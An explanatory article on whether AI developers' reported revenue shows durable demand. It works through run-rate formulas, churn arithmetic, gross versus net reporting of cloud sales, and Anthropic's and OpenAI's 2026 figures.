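# AI company revenue as evidence of lasting demand: what the reported figures measure and what they leave out

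## What would make an AI firm's revenue durable?

AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train large language models and sell access to them. Their sales have grown very fast, and executives and investors often cite this growth as proof that the business is viable. Sceptics reply that customers may be experimenting, or paying less than the service costs, and that the revenue could stop. Both sides rely mostly on the same few published totals.

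Outsiders had little detailed information about AI companies' finances until autumn 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus (Form S-1), the document a company gives the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and most of what the public knows about its results comes from press reports. Anthropic's accounts are therefore the most detailed available, but they may not represent the industry, because the two companies differ a good deal in who pays them and how.

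### How AI developers earn money

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings and usage-based APIs. (An API is a connection through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model.)

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee however much they use the model. That makes the income fairly easy to forecast, but heavy users cost more to serve than light ones. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and gets about half of its revenue from consumers and half from businesses, according to a third-quarter summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

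Under consumption pricing, customers pay for the amount they use, typically per token, the unit of text or other data by which developers meter model use. Claude Opus 5's list price is $5 per million tokens that the customer sends in and $25 per million that the model writes, according to PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes in a Morningstar interview, *How Anthropic makes money*. A job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $1.50, so a company that runs it ten thousand times a month pays $15,000. If the company runs half as many jobs, its bill halves too. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from enterprise customers on such terms. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they accounted for about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026.

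Developers also sell AI models through cloud companies, whose existing business customers can buy them alongside computing power. Amazon's and Google's clouds handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales and kept about 16% of that revenue, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an account of Reuters' reporting on a draft of the prospectus. Anthropic and OpenAI record some of these sales differently, so their totals are not directly comparable, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

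Advertising is the newest source of revenue, and of the two firms only OpenAI has it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no advertising income in Anthropic's prospectus and no sign of a plan to seek any. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT's adverts had reached $1 billion in annualised or "run-rate" revenue, which is sales over a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the figure at $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). Advertising is somewhat indirect evidence of demand for AI, because the person using the model pays nothing. Advertisers pay for that person's attention, which is unusually valuable on Cyber Monday.

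### From a signed contract to a profit

People use "sales" to mean several different quantities, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose a law firm signs a one-year contract on 1 January for an AI assistant at $10,000 a month. The developer immediately invoices the law firm for the first six months, and the law firm pays in March. Serving the law firm costs the developer $6,000 a month, mostly for inference (running the trained model to answer requests). The contract's share of research, salaries and marketing is another $7,000 a month.

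| Measure | What it counts | January | January to March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | Value of the contracts that customers sign | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Billings | Invoices that the developer sends | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Recognised revenue | Sales that belong to the period under accounting rules, here the months of service delivered | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Cash received | Money that arrives | $0 | $60,000 |
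| Gross profit | Revenue minus the direct cost of the service | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Operating profit | Revenue minus all running costs | −$3,000 | −$9,000 |

A press release could truthfully lead with the $120,000, and a sceptical article could lead with the loss. If the law firm had chosen consumption pricing with no minimum spend, there would be no booking, and the developer would bill each month's use afterwards. If the law firm then spent $10,000 in January and nothing for the rest of the year, January's run-rate of $120,000 would exceed the year's actual revenue by $110,000.

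Anthropic's first half of 2026 shows how far these measures can diverge. Rijo gives revenue of $16.3 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Of that net loss, $72.4 billion was a change in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which involved no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company had to revalue the notes because its stock had risen, and he puts cash flow for the same six months at plus $3.9 billion. Share-based pay accounts for some of the gap between the operating loss and the cash flow, since it added $2.2 billion to costs without using cash. The net loss is close to useless as evidence about customers. The operating loss is better evidence, though it combines the cost of serving today's customers with the cost of research on future models.

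A firm can also record revenue before it receives the cash. According to 龙, customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it.

### Three separate questions

An AI firm's revenue is durable if most of it would continue, at prices above cost, without new sales, subsidies or outside funding. Each of these can keep total revenue up for a while. New sales can hide the loss of old customers. A subsidy, here a price below cost that investors in effect pay for, attracts buyers who might not pay the full price. Outside funding supports buyers as well as sellers, because a start-up that spends its investors' money on AI can keep buying only while those investors keep funding it. Developers won't stop making new sales to test durability, so outsiders have to estimate how much revenue would remain.

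Durable revenue depends partly on whether customers keep buying. Before the prospectus appeared, Rolfes called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". The prospectus supported his description, since Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A customer might do so even while finding the product useful. Rolfes mentions Uber, which supposedly received an AI bill so large that it questioned the whole arrangement.

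Durable revenue also depends on whether customers will pay more than the service costs to provide. By Kahn's account, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. Revenue covered the cost of serving customers several times over, but that may not be the only cost to count. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that compared poorly with rivals'. If customers leave whenever a developer's models fall behind, some research spending is needed just to keep them, and prices have to cover that too.

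Revenue can last and exceed running costs without ever repaying the investors. Anthropic's signed purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, although the commitments stretch over some two decades. Shareholders need more revenue than it would take to meet these commitments. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least five times the third-quarter pace, and gross margins (gross profit as a share of revenue) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook thought its own second-quarter estimate of about 44%, drawn from data on computing,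 confirmed the margin, but that no disclosure could confirm the revenue.

The definition of durable revenue covers the first two questions but not the third, so a firm can have durable revenue and still be a bad investment.

People who treat profitability and durable revenue as one question tend to talk past each other. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue rose from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion, while its operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 凤凰网. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability". An optimist can answer that the adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%, so sales grew faster than losses. Both points are correct, but neither shows whether the customers will still be there in a year.

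### Two firms with the same run-rate

Suppose two firms, A and B, each take in $1 billion in revenue this month, so both can announce an annual run-rate of $12 billion. A loses 5% of its revenue each month as customers leave or cut back, while B loses 20%. Each replaces the loss with new sales.

If a firm has revenue *R* this month, loses a share *c* of it each month and adds *N* in new sales, next month's revenue is (1 − *c*)*R* + *N*, which stays level when *N* = *cR*. To keep revenue level, A needs $50 million of new business a month and B needs $200 million. Over a year, B has to win $2.4 billion of new monthly revenue, more than twice its current monthly revenue, to end up where it started.

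Now let new sales stop. After twelve months, monthly revenue is *R*(1 − *c*)¹², and the two firms come apart:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate today | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Share of revenue lost each month | 5% | 20% |
| Monthly revenue after a year without new sales | about $540 million | about $69 million |
| Total revenue over that year | about $8.7 billion | about $3.7 billion |

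Nobody could have distinguished the two by the headline figure. The example is simplified in at least one respect, since it holds the monthly rate of loss constant. If the least committed customers leave first, that rate falls over time, and B's revenue might settle well above $69 million.

Growth rates also don't show how much existing revenue a firm is losing. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 13.6% a month. If it was losing 5% of its existing revenue each month, new business had to equal 18.6% of the previous month's revenue, and if it was losing 20%, new business had to equal 33.6%. The quarterly totals are consistent with both rates of loss. Telling them apart requires retention measures, which follow the same customers from one period to the next.

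### Why fast growth still counts as evidence

The growth is still meaningful. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Few products have reached such sums so quickly. Because these customers paid, their purchases are stronger evidence of demand than favorable survey answers or free use. The customers are also numerous and varied. More than 11,900 of them each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months. Users of its Claude Enterprise product who do not write code average under $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

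Consumption pricing strengthens the point, because a metered customer who stops using the model stops paying, whereas a company can go on paying for subscriptions its staff have abandoned. The loose contracts that worry sceptics can also support the optimists' case. If customers can leave at short notice and their combined spending still rises every quarter, contracts are not what keeps them. Falling prices need not reduce total spending either. Rolfes cites July data from Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, showing that the average price per token fell 13.6% but the number of tokens rose 59%, so spending rose 37%.

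Sustained growth puts some limit on how much revenue a firm can be losing. To grow at Anthropic's pace, a firm like B must find new business worth a third of its revenue every month, and eventually it runs out of people to sell to. The longer the growth lasts, the less plausible a 20% monthly loss becomes.

Anthropic's revenue has a short track record. About 87% of all the revenue it had recorded by the end of September 2026 came in the preceding nine months, so customers have not yet had to include most of that spending in a second annual budget.

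Anthropic's quarterly growth fell to 47% in the third quarter from 144% in the second, and the company returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's growth sped up over the same months, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits new models, a focus on AI agents and "aggressive price cuts". Sales won by cutting prices are evidence of demand at the lower price. If some of those sales would otherwise have gone to Anthropic, demand for AI may be durable even though no single developer's share of it is.

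A general cutback in AI spending would hit every developer at once. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America in June as entering a phase of "sticker shock", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Anthropic's prospectus warns investors to expect slower growth over time. The company must pay for much of the computing power it has agreed to buy, however little its customers use.

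## How is a revenue run-rate calculated, and how well does it predict?

An AI company that announces a run-rate of $50 billion has usually not earned $50 billion in any year. But run-rates come out sooner than accounts, and for a private company like OpenAI they are often the only public revenue figures.

### Ways of scaling up

The simplest ways to calculate a run-rate are to multiply last month's revenue by 12 or last quarter's by 4. If revenue is growing, the monthly method gives a higher figure. For example, if a firm takes in $80 million in July, $90 million in August and $100 million in September, the quarterly method gives $1.08 billion and the monthly method gives $1.2 billion. A shorter period makes the figure more current, but also more easily distorted by one unusual week. Some companies annualise a single day's revenue, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly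 stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

Strictly, annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of subscriptions under contract. The law firm in the earlier example, which signed up for a year at $10,000 a month, adds $120,000 to the developer's ARR. Treating that amount as recurring assumes that the firm will honour its contract and renew it after December.

Annualising usage requires assuming much more. If the law firm pays by the token instead, a figure of $120,000 based on January's use depends on the assumptions that the lawyers will keep giving the model as much work, that each job will keep using as many tokens, and that the price per token won't fall, though the firm has promised none of this. A monthly subscription falls between the two, since the amount is fixed but the subscriber can cancel.

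Companies often use "ARR" loosely for any run-rate, and no accounting standard prevents this. *Anthropic's S-1*, a guide from the investment platform Augment, adds that some firms annualise recent bookings instead of recent revenue. A start-up can use the term even more loosely. Suppose one has $2 million of signed annual subscriptions. Three large companies are also paying $50,000 a month each for three-month pilots, and a fourth has agreed verbally to spend $1 million a year. Usage brings in about $5,000 on a normal day and $20,000 on the best day of the month.

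Under the strict definition, this start-up's ARR is $2 million. Counting the pilots as if they ran all year adds $1.8 million, and the unsigned deal adds another $1 million. Multiplying the best day's revenue by 365 adds $7.3 million, whereas a normal day would have added $1.8 million. The start-up could therefore announce ARR of $12.1 million, six times the strict figure, without inventing any customers.

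### The formulas that Anthropic and OpenAI use

Anthropic's formula became public in May 2026, when Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews cited an unnamed source in a report quoted by Willison (2026). The company multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. Its second prospectus amendment, dated 10 November, uses the same formula, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

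A developer with $800 million of metered sales in 28 days and $200 million of monthly subscriptions would report a run-rate of 13 × $800 million + 12 × $200 million, or $12.8 billion. Metered sales are multiplied by 13 because thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, about a year. Every 28-day period also contains 20 weekdays, whereas calendar months contain between 20 and 23. If a company that sells mainly to businesses used calendar months instead, its run-rate would vary with the number of weekdays in the month.

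Holidays still affect the run-rate. If business customers halved their use for two of the four weeks around Christmas, the metered part would drop by a quarter, even if every customer's use went back to normal in January. Anthropic acknowledges this in the prospectus. By Ehsan's account, it also tells investors there that the figure is not a forecast, does not replace revenue under accounting rules and has not been independently verified. The run-rate can also include money from customers Anthropic later finds have broken its usage policies, and some of that money presumably won't recur.

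Before the filing, PitchBook's Rolfes complained to Morningstar that "we don't even know how Anthropic tracks" its numbers. OpenAI's method is still largely unknown, and the company declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run-rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal description in which OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage based on recent data. That resembles Anthropic's formula, but the description doesn't specify how recent the data are.

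### How growth separates the run-rate from past revenue

Even an honestly calculated run-rate is always well above a fast-growing firm's revenue over the past year. If the firm grows at a steady rate, the size of the gap depends only on that rate.

Let *R* be the latest month's revenue and *g* the monthly growth rate, and write *q* = 1/(1 + *g*). Revenue was *qR* the month before, *q*²*R* the month before that, and so on. The last twelve months therefore add up to

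*R*(1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*¹¹) = *R*(1 − *q*¹²)/(1 − *q*).

The run-rate is 12*R*. Dividing it by the twelve-month total gives

12(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*¹²).

| Monthly growth | Run-rate divided by revenue of the last 12 months |
|---|---|
| −5% | 0.74 |
| 0% | 1 |
| 5% | 1.29 |
| 10% | 1.60 |
| 20% | 2.25 |
| 30% | 2.89 |

A firm whose revenue has grown by 20% a month and that announces a run-rate of $22.5 billion has taken in about $10 billion over the past year. The run-rate is more than twice the year's revenue because of that growth, so the gap isn't evidence that the firm misreported either figure.

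The ratio can also show whether growth has been steady. Anthropic's run-rate was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026, by Ehsan's calculation, and its revenue over the preceding twelve months was about $35.3 billion, a ratio of 2.0. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, equivalent to growth of about 23% a month. Steady growth at that rate would have produced a ratio of nearly 2.5, but the actual ratio was lower because growth slowed towards the end of the year-long period.

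Revenue over the next twelve months will equal today's run-rate only if monthly revenue stays the same. If monthly revenue grows steadily by 10% a month, the twelve-month total will be almost twice the run-rate. If a firm loses 5% of its revenue each month and makes no new sales, like firm A in the earlier example, the total will be 73% of the run-rate.

### Announcements and accounts

Anthropic announced several run-rates before it published any accounts, so readers could not check them until the prospectus came out. Rijo reports most of the quarterly figures from the filings. The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 come from subtraction, using totals for longer periods. The first figure in the table comes from *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

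| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | $197 million | |
| January to March 2025 | $376 million | +91% |
| April to June 2025 | $787 million | +109% |
| July to September 2025 | $1,382 million | +76% |
| October to December 2025 | $2,040 million | +48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4,731 million | +132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11,555 million | +144% |
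| July to September 2026 | $16,956 million | +47% |

Dividing an announced run-rate by 12 gives the monthly revenue it implies, which can be compared with the quarter's monthly average. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives Anthropic's run-rate for July 2025, and Augment gives the figures Anthropic released with its February and May 2026 funding rounds. The July 2026 figure became public in August and appears in Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO*.

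| Run-rate | Implied monthly revenue | Average monthly revenue in that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: $4 billion | $0.33 billion | $0.46 billion |
| February 2026: $14 billion | $1.17 billion | $1.58 billion |
| May 2026: $47 billion | $3.92 billion | $3.85 billion |
| July 2026: $65 billion | $5.42 billion | $5.65 billion |

The gap between each run-rate figure and the average for its quarter is consistent with when the figure was measured. The May figure is within 2% of the average, and May was the middle month. The July 2026 figure is 4% below the average, and July was the first month of a quarter in which revenue rose a little. The July 2025 and February figures are further below their averages, but revenue was climbing steeply in both quarters. July 2025 was also a first month, and the 28 days used for the February figure would have included part of January.

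Anthropic's run-rates seem to have been accurate for the months they described. If the company had annualised its best days or counted unsigned deals, its accounts should have shown much less revenue than the announcements implied, and they didn't. Both sets of numbers come from Anthropic, and Rijo notes that the accounts for 2026 are unaudited. Still, a company has much more to lose from a false figure in a prospectus than from one in a press release.

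The same run-rates were poor forecasts. Anthropic had a run-rate of $4 billion in July 2025 but took in $19.7 billion from that month through June 2026, about five times as much. Its May 2026 run-rate of $47 billion is also likely to prove too low, since Anthropic took in roughly $24 billion from July to October alone, estimating October from its run-rate.

Anthropic's own forecasts were also too low. It told investors that its run-rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July 2026, according to The Next Web, and the run-rate reached $65 billion. It reportedly projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to Augment, and took in 6% more.

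A run-rate understates future revenue if revenue rises and overstates it if revenue falls. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has only risen so far, so I don't think the record shows that AI run-rates are conservative in general.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

Anthropic's growth within the third quarter of 2026 was weaker than the quarterly figure of 47% suggests. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, noticed that revenue for August and September can be estimated from July's run-rate and the quarter's total. Based on the final accounts, July brought in about $5.4 billion of the quarter's $17 billion, which leaves $11.5 billion for the other two months, or about $5.8 billion each. If revenue grew steadily from July, it grew by only about 4% a month.

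Most of the 47% increase had therefore happened before August. If Anthropic had earned July's revenue in each of the three months, the quarter's total would still have been 41% higher than the previous quarter's. A quarterly total combines three months of revenue, so a slowdown shows up in it late.

Anthropic described its growth to prospective investors in mid-October as rapid but slowing, according to Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*. It did not give them a run-rate for September, and Blodget suspected that the figure would have looked unimpressive. Observers offered several explanations for the slowdown, with quite different implications for durable revenue:

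- **Season.** August is a slow month for business. Blodget doubted that this was enough, since September should have made up for it and so young a product rarely has such sharp seasons. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the same quarter, though about half of it comes from consumers, whose subscriptions don't dip when offices empty.
- **Limited computing capacity.** Anthropic may have been unable to serve all the demand it had, which Blodget called "a high-quality problem". The company spent $5 billion in the quarter on short-term computing that cost significantly more than its long-term supply, as Rijo reports. That suggests it was short of capacity, although some of the computing may have gone to research.
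- **Rival models.** Mowshowitz points to users' dislike of three successive Claude Opus models, to concerns over how another model, Fable, retains data, and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.
- **Cheaper models.** Blodget cites usage data suggesting that companies were moving some of their work to Chinese models.
- **Lower prices.** Price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters, according to Nolan. Adding that back would raise the quarter's growth only from 47% to 52%, so price cuts explain little of the slowdown.

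Growth then picked up in October. Anthropic had left that month's run-rate blank in its amendment of 2 November, but the next amendment put it at about $81 billion. (This is separate from the $81.3 billion the company raised in its share sale later in November.) Ehsan calculated that the run-rate had risen about 14% in a month. Mowshowitz had expected a fourth-quarter recovery, and he was right for October at least. The rebound is consistent with a seasonal dip, new computing capacity or customers returning from rivals. It is harder to reconcile with a general loss of interest in AI, though it covers only one month.

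OpenAI went the other way. Its run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected internally, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, whom Forlini cites. In October, OpenAI reportedly expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, as Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) recalls. (That target is distinct from the $70 billion that OpenAI had supposedly already reached in September, a figure that later reports cut sharply.)

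The stall followed very fast growth. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion averages $3.3 billion a month, while a run-rate of $50 billion implies $4.2 billion a month. If both figures are right and measure sales in the same way, revenue must have grown by roughly 28% a month during the quarter, from about $2.6 billion in July. Extending that trend into the autumn would have produced a badly wrong forecast within weeks.

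The plateau began around the start of October, so GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November, can hardly account for it. The Journal's sources nonetheless partly blamed the model's poor reception. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of API spending, against 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. Google's well-received Neon model, which Forlini mentions among the competitive pressures, arrived even later than GPT-6.2.

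Anthropic's recovery fits the dates better. Its run-rate rose by about $10 billion in October, just as OpenAI's stopped growing. In August and September, OpenAI's run-rate had surged while Anthropic's stayed almost flat. Customers may have been moving their spending to whichever developer had the better models at the time. The totals can't prove this because they don't track individual customers, but if it is true, a run-rate partly measures a developer's current lead over its rivals.

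OpenAI responded to the reports by calling itself "rapidly growing" and noting that its enterprise run-rate had doubled in the third quarter. That does not contradict the Journal's report, which covered the months after that quarter. The fourth-quarter accounts may cause the same confusion, because if OpenAI's revenue stays at its September level through December, the quarter will bring in about $12.5 billion and the company will be able to announce 25% quarterly growth even though revenue has not risen since September.

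### Forecasting from a short history

With so few quarters of data, forecasts depend mostly on which past period the forecaster extends. In late October, Cape Fear Advisors used Anthropic's prospectus to forecast the company's revenue for the next year. Extending the third quarter's slowdown gave about $82 billion, while the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the same filing gave about $193 billion.

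It is hard to choose between them. Anthropic's growth also dropped in late 2025, to 48% in a quarter, but the two fastest quarters in the company's published series came later. Anthropic was then an eighth of its present size, though, and it is much easier to double $2 billion than $17 billion.

The lower forecast, $82 billion, also looks less cautious than it did in October. It is almost exactly what Anthropic would take in over a year at October's pace, so it makes no allowance for a fall in revenue.

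## Why do two firms report different revenue from the same sale?

Anthropic's run-rate was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion. Part of the gap comes from how the two firms count sales made through cloud companies. When a customer buys access to a model this way, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI has counted only the part it receives. US accounting rules permit both treatments. The firms' run-rate formulas are similar, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quotes in *AI*, so they don't explain the gap.

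### Principal or agent

Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue from customers, when several companies take part in a sale, each must decide whether it is the principal, which provides the service, or an agent, which arranges for another company to provide it. A principal records everything the customer pays as revenue (gross reporting), while an agent records only its fee or commission (net reporting).

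A company is the principal if it controls the service before the customer receives it. Control means that the company can decide how to use the service and gets most of the benefit from it. That is hard to observe when the service is a few seconds of a model's output, so the standard offers three indicators:

- who is mainly responsible for delivering the service and for putting it right if it fails;
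- who loses money if the service goes unsold, for example because servers stand idle;
- who sets the price.

No single indicator determines whether a firm is a principal or an agent. A travel website that sells a hotel room for $200 and passes $170 to the hotel is normally an agent and reports $30 of revenue. If the website had bought the room in advance, at its own risk, and set the price, it would probably be a principal and report $200.

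Sales of models through cloud companies are harder to classify. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon manages the bank's account and bills it, but Anthropic built the model. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud companies as distributors, according to the report that Parekh quotes. OpenAI regarded Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, because Microsoft directly controlled that service and had exclusive rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property.

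Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that even two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about how to report revenue, depending on their contracts and on what they argue to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts differ, so their different accounting treatments are not a sign that either company is misapplying the rules. But Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes an internal memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of overstating its revenue and pointed to Anthropic's revenue-sharing arrangements with Amazon and Google.

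### One sale of $100

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20 and passes $80 to the developer. Running the model costs the developer $40. If the developer reports gross revenue of $100, it must also record the cloud company's $20 as a cost, which it could plausibly do in either of two cost categories.

| | Gross, with the $20 as a selling expense | Gross, with the $20 as a cost of the service | Net |
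|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Direct cost of the service | $40 | $60 | $40 |
| Gross profit | $60 | $40 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Selling expense | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Profit on the sale | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 40% | 40% | 50% |

The developer makes $40 in every case, but its gross margin can be 40%, 50% or 60%. The margin is highest when the developer reports gross revenue and treats the cloud company's $20 share as a selling expense, because the $20 is then counted in revenue but not in the cost of the service. An investor who compared that 60% with the 50% of a firm that reports net revenue might wrongly conclude that the first firm's models were cheaper to run.

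Gross and net revenue grow at different rates when customers switch between buying directly and buying through clouds. Suppose customers spend $100 million with the developer directly and $100 million through clouds, on the same terms as before. Gross revenue is $200 million and net revenue is $180 million. The next year, customers spend the same total but buy everything directly. Gross revenue stays at $200 million, while net revenue rises 11% to $200 million. The developer is $20 million better off, although customers have bought no more AI than the year before.

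This effect is much larger if the developer receives only a small part of each cloud sale. If it received $20 of every $100, its net revenue would start at $120 million and the same switch would raise it by 67%. If customers instead moved from direct contracts to the cloud, the revenue of a developer that reports net would fall sharply even if demand did not fall.

The choice between gross and net reporting also affects valuations, since investors often price young companies at a multiple of revenue. If a developer is worth $1 billion and makes $100 million of sales a year, all through cloud providers that keep 20%, its value is 10 times its gross revenue of $100 million or 12.5 times its net revenue of $80 million. An investor who applied the net multiple of 12.5 to an identical firm that reported gross revenue would value it at $1.25 billion.

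### What Anthropic and OpenAI record

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude. Anthropic records the full price as revenue and counts the partners' share as a sales and marketing expense (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). This treatment produced the 60% margin above.

The effect on Anthropic is modest. Amazon and Google took 16% of the sales they handled for it in 2025, which came to roughly $345 million, or 7.5% of Anthropic's total revenue. Counting their share as a cost of the service would have lowered Anthropic's gross margin by 7.5 percentage points. Net reporting would have lowered its revenue by 7.5%, within the 6% to 10% range that a source familiar with its finances gave Axios.

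Advisers on share sales expected the SEC to raise the issue with both companies, according to the report in Parekh. There is no sign that the SEC made Anthropic switch to net reporting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, close to the $4.5 billion that The Information had reported months earlier, whereas net reporting would have produced about $4.2 billion. The filing does not show that the SEC endorsed the method, since its cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

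OpenAI has reported revenue both gross and net, although it is often described as a net reporter. Under their revenue-sharing agreements, OpenAI gave Microsoft 20% of its own revenue and reported its sales before that deduction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. A $20 payment for ChatGPT therefore added $20 to OpenAI's revenue, although $4 of it went to Microsoft. Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models to Azure customers and gave OpenAI 20% of the proceeds. OpenAI recorded only that 20% as revenue.

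Both treatments fit the principal-or-agent test. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and sells it to subscribers, so Microsoft's share is a cost to OpenAI, much like a royalty. Microsoft provided the service on Azure, and OpenAI received a royalty-like payment.

| A customer pays $100 for | Developer's reported revenue | What the developer keeps, before its other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, bought from Anthropic | $100 | $100 |
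| Claude, through Amazon's or Google's cloud | $100 | about $84 |
| ChatGPT, bought from OpenAI | $100 | $80 |
| An OpenAI model, through Azure | $20 | $20 |

These terms applied in early 2026, but OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from Azure sales around April, when it and Microsoft revised their agreement (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). It is less clear how OpenAI treats its newer sales through Amazon. The Information could not establish this in March. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL in October, reports that OpenAI excludes sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds from its revenue.

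Switching methods would change OpenAI's reported revenue far more than Anthropic's, because OpenAI kept so little of each Azure sale. On a $100 cloud sale, OpenAI would report $80 more under Anthropic's gross method, while Anthropic would report $16 less under OpenAI's net method.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's "annual recurring revenue" had reached almost $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. That would have put OpenAI nearly level with Anthropic, which had overtaken it in quarterly revenue only that spring. Mills did not mention gross or net reporting.

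Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors a figure of nearly $50 billion for the end of September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the earlier, higher figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by counting partners' sales in full, because investors had wanted to compare the two companies by Anthropic's method. A source in Wheatley (2026), *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, gave the same explanation and put the higher figure at $68 billion.

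News organisations disagreed about who had prepared the figure, according to Dina. The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors, and CNN's source said it did not come from OpenAI. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated nearly $70 billion to investors at a separate event. The Information traced the reports to an estimate by one unnamed investor, who had heard OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, say the run-rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

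The Information's version raises the possibility of a simple mistake. In August, news outlets had reported that OpenAI's run-rate passed $40 billion, and adding 70% to $40 billion gives $68 billion. But Friar measured the 70% growth from the end of June, when the run-rate must have been about $29 billion if it was nearly $50 billion three months later. (That fits OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, which is about $27 billion when multiplied by four.) An investor who applied the 70% to August's figure would have counted half the summer's growth twice. Nobody has reported that this happened, and the match may be a coincidence.

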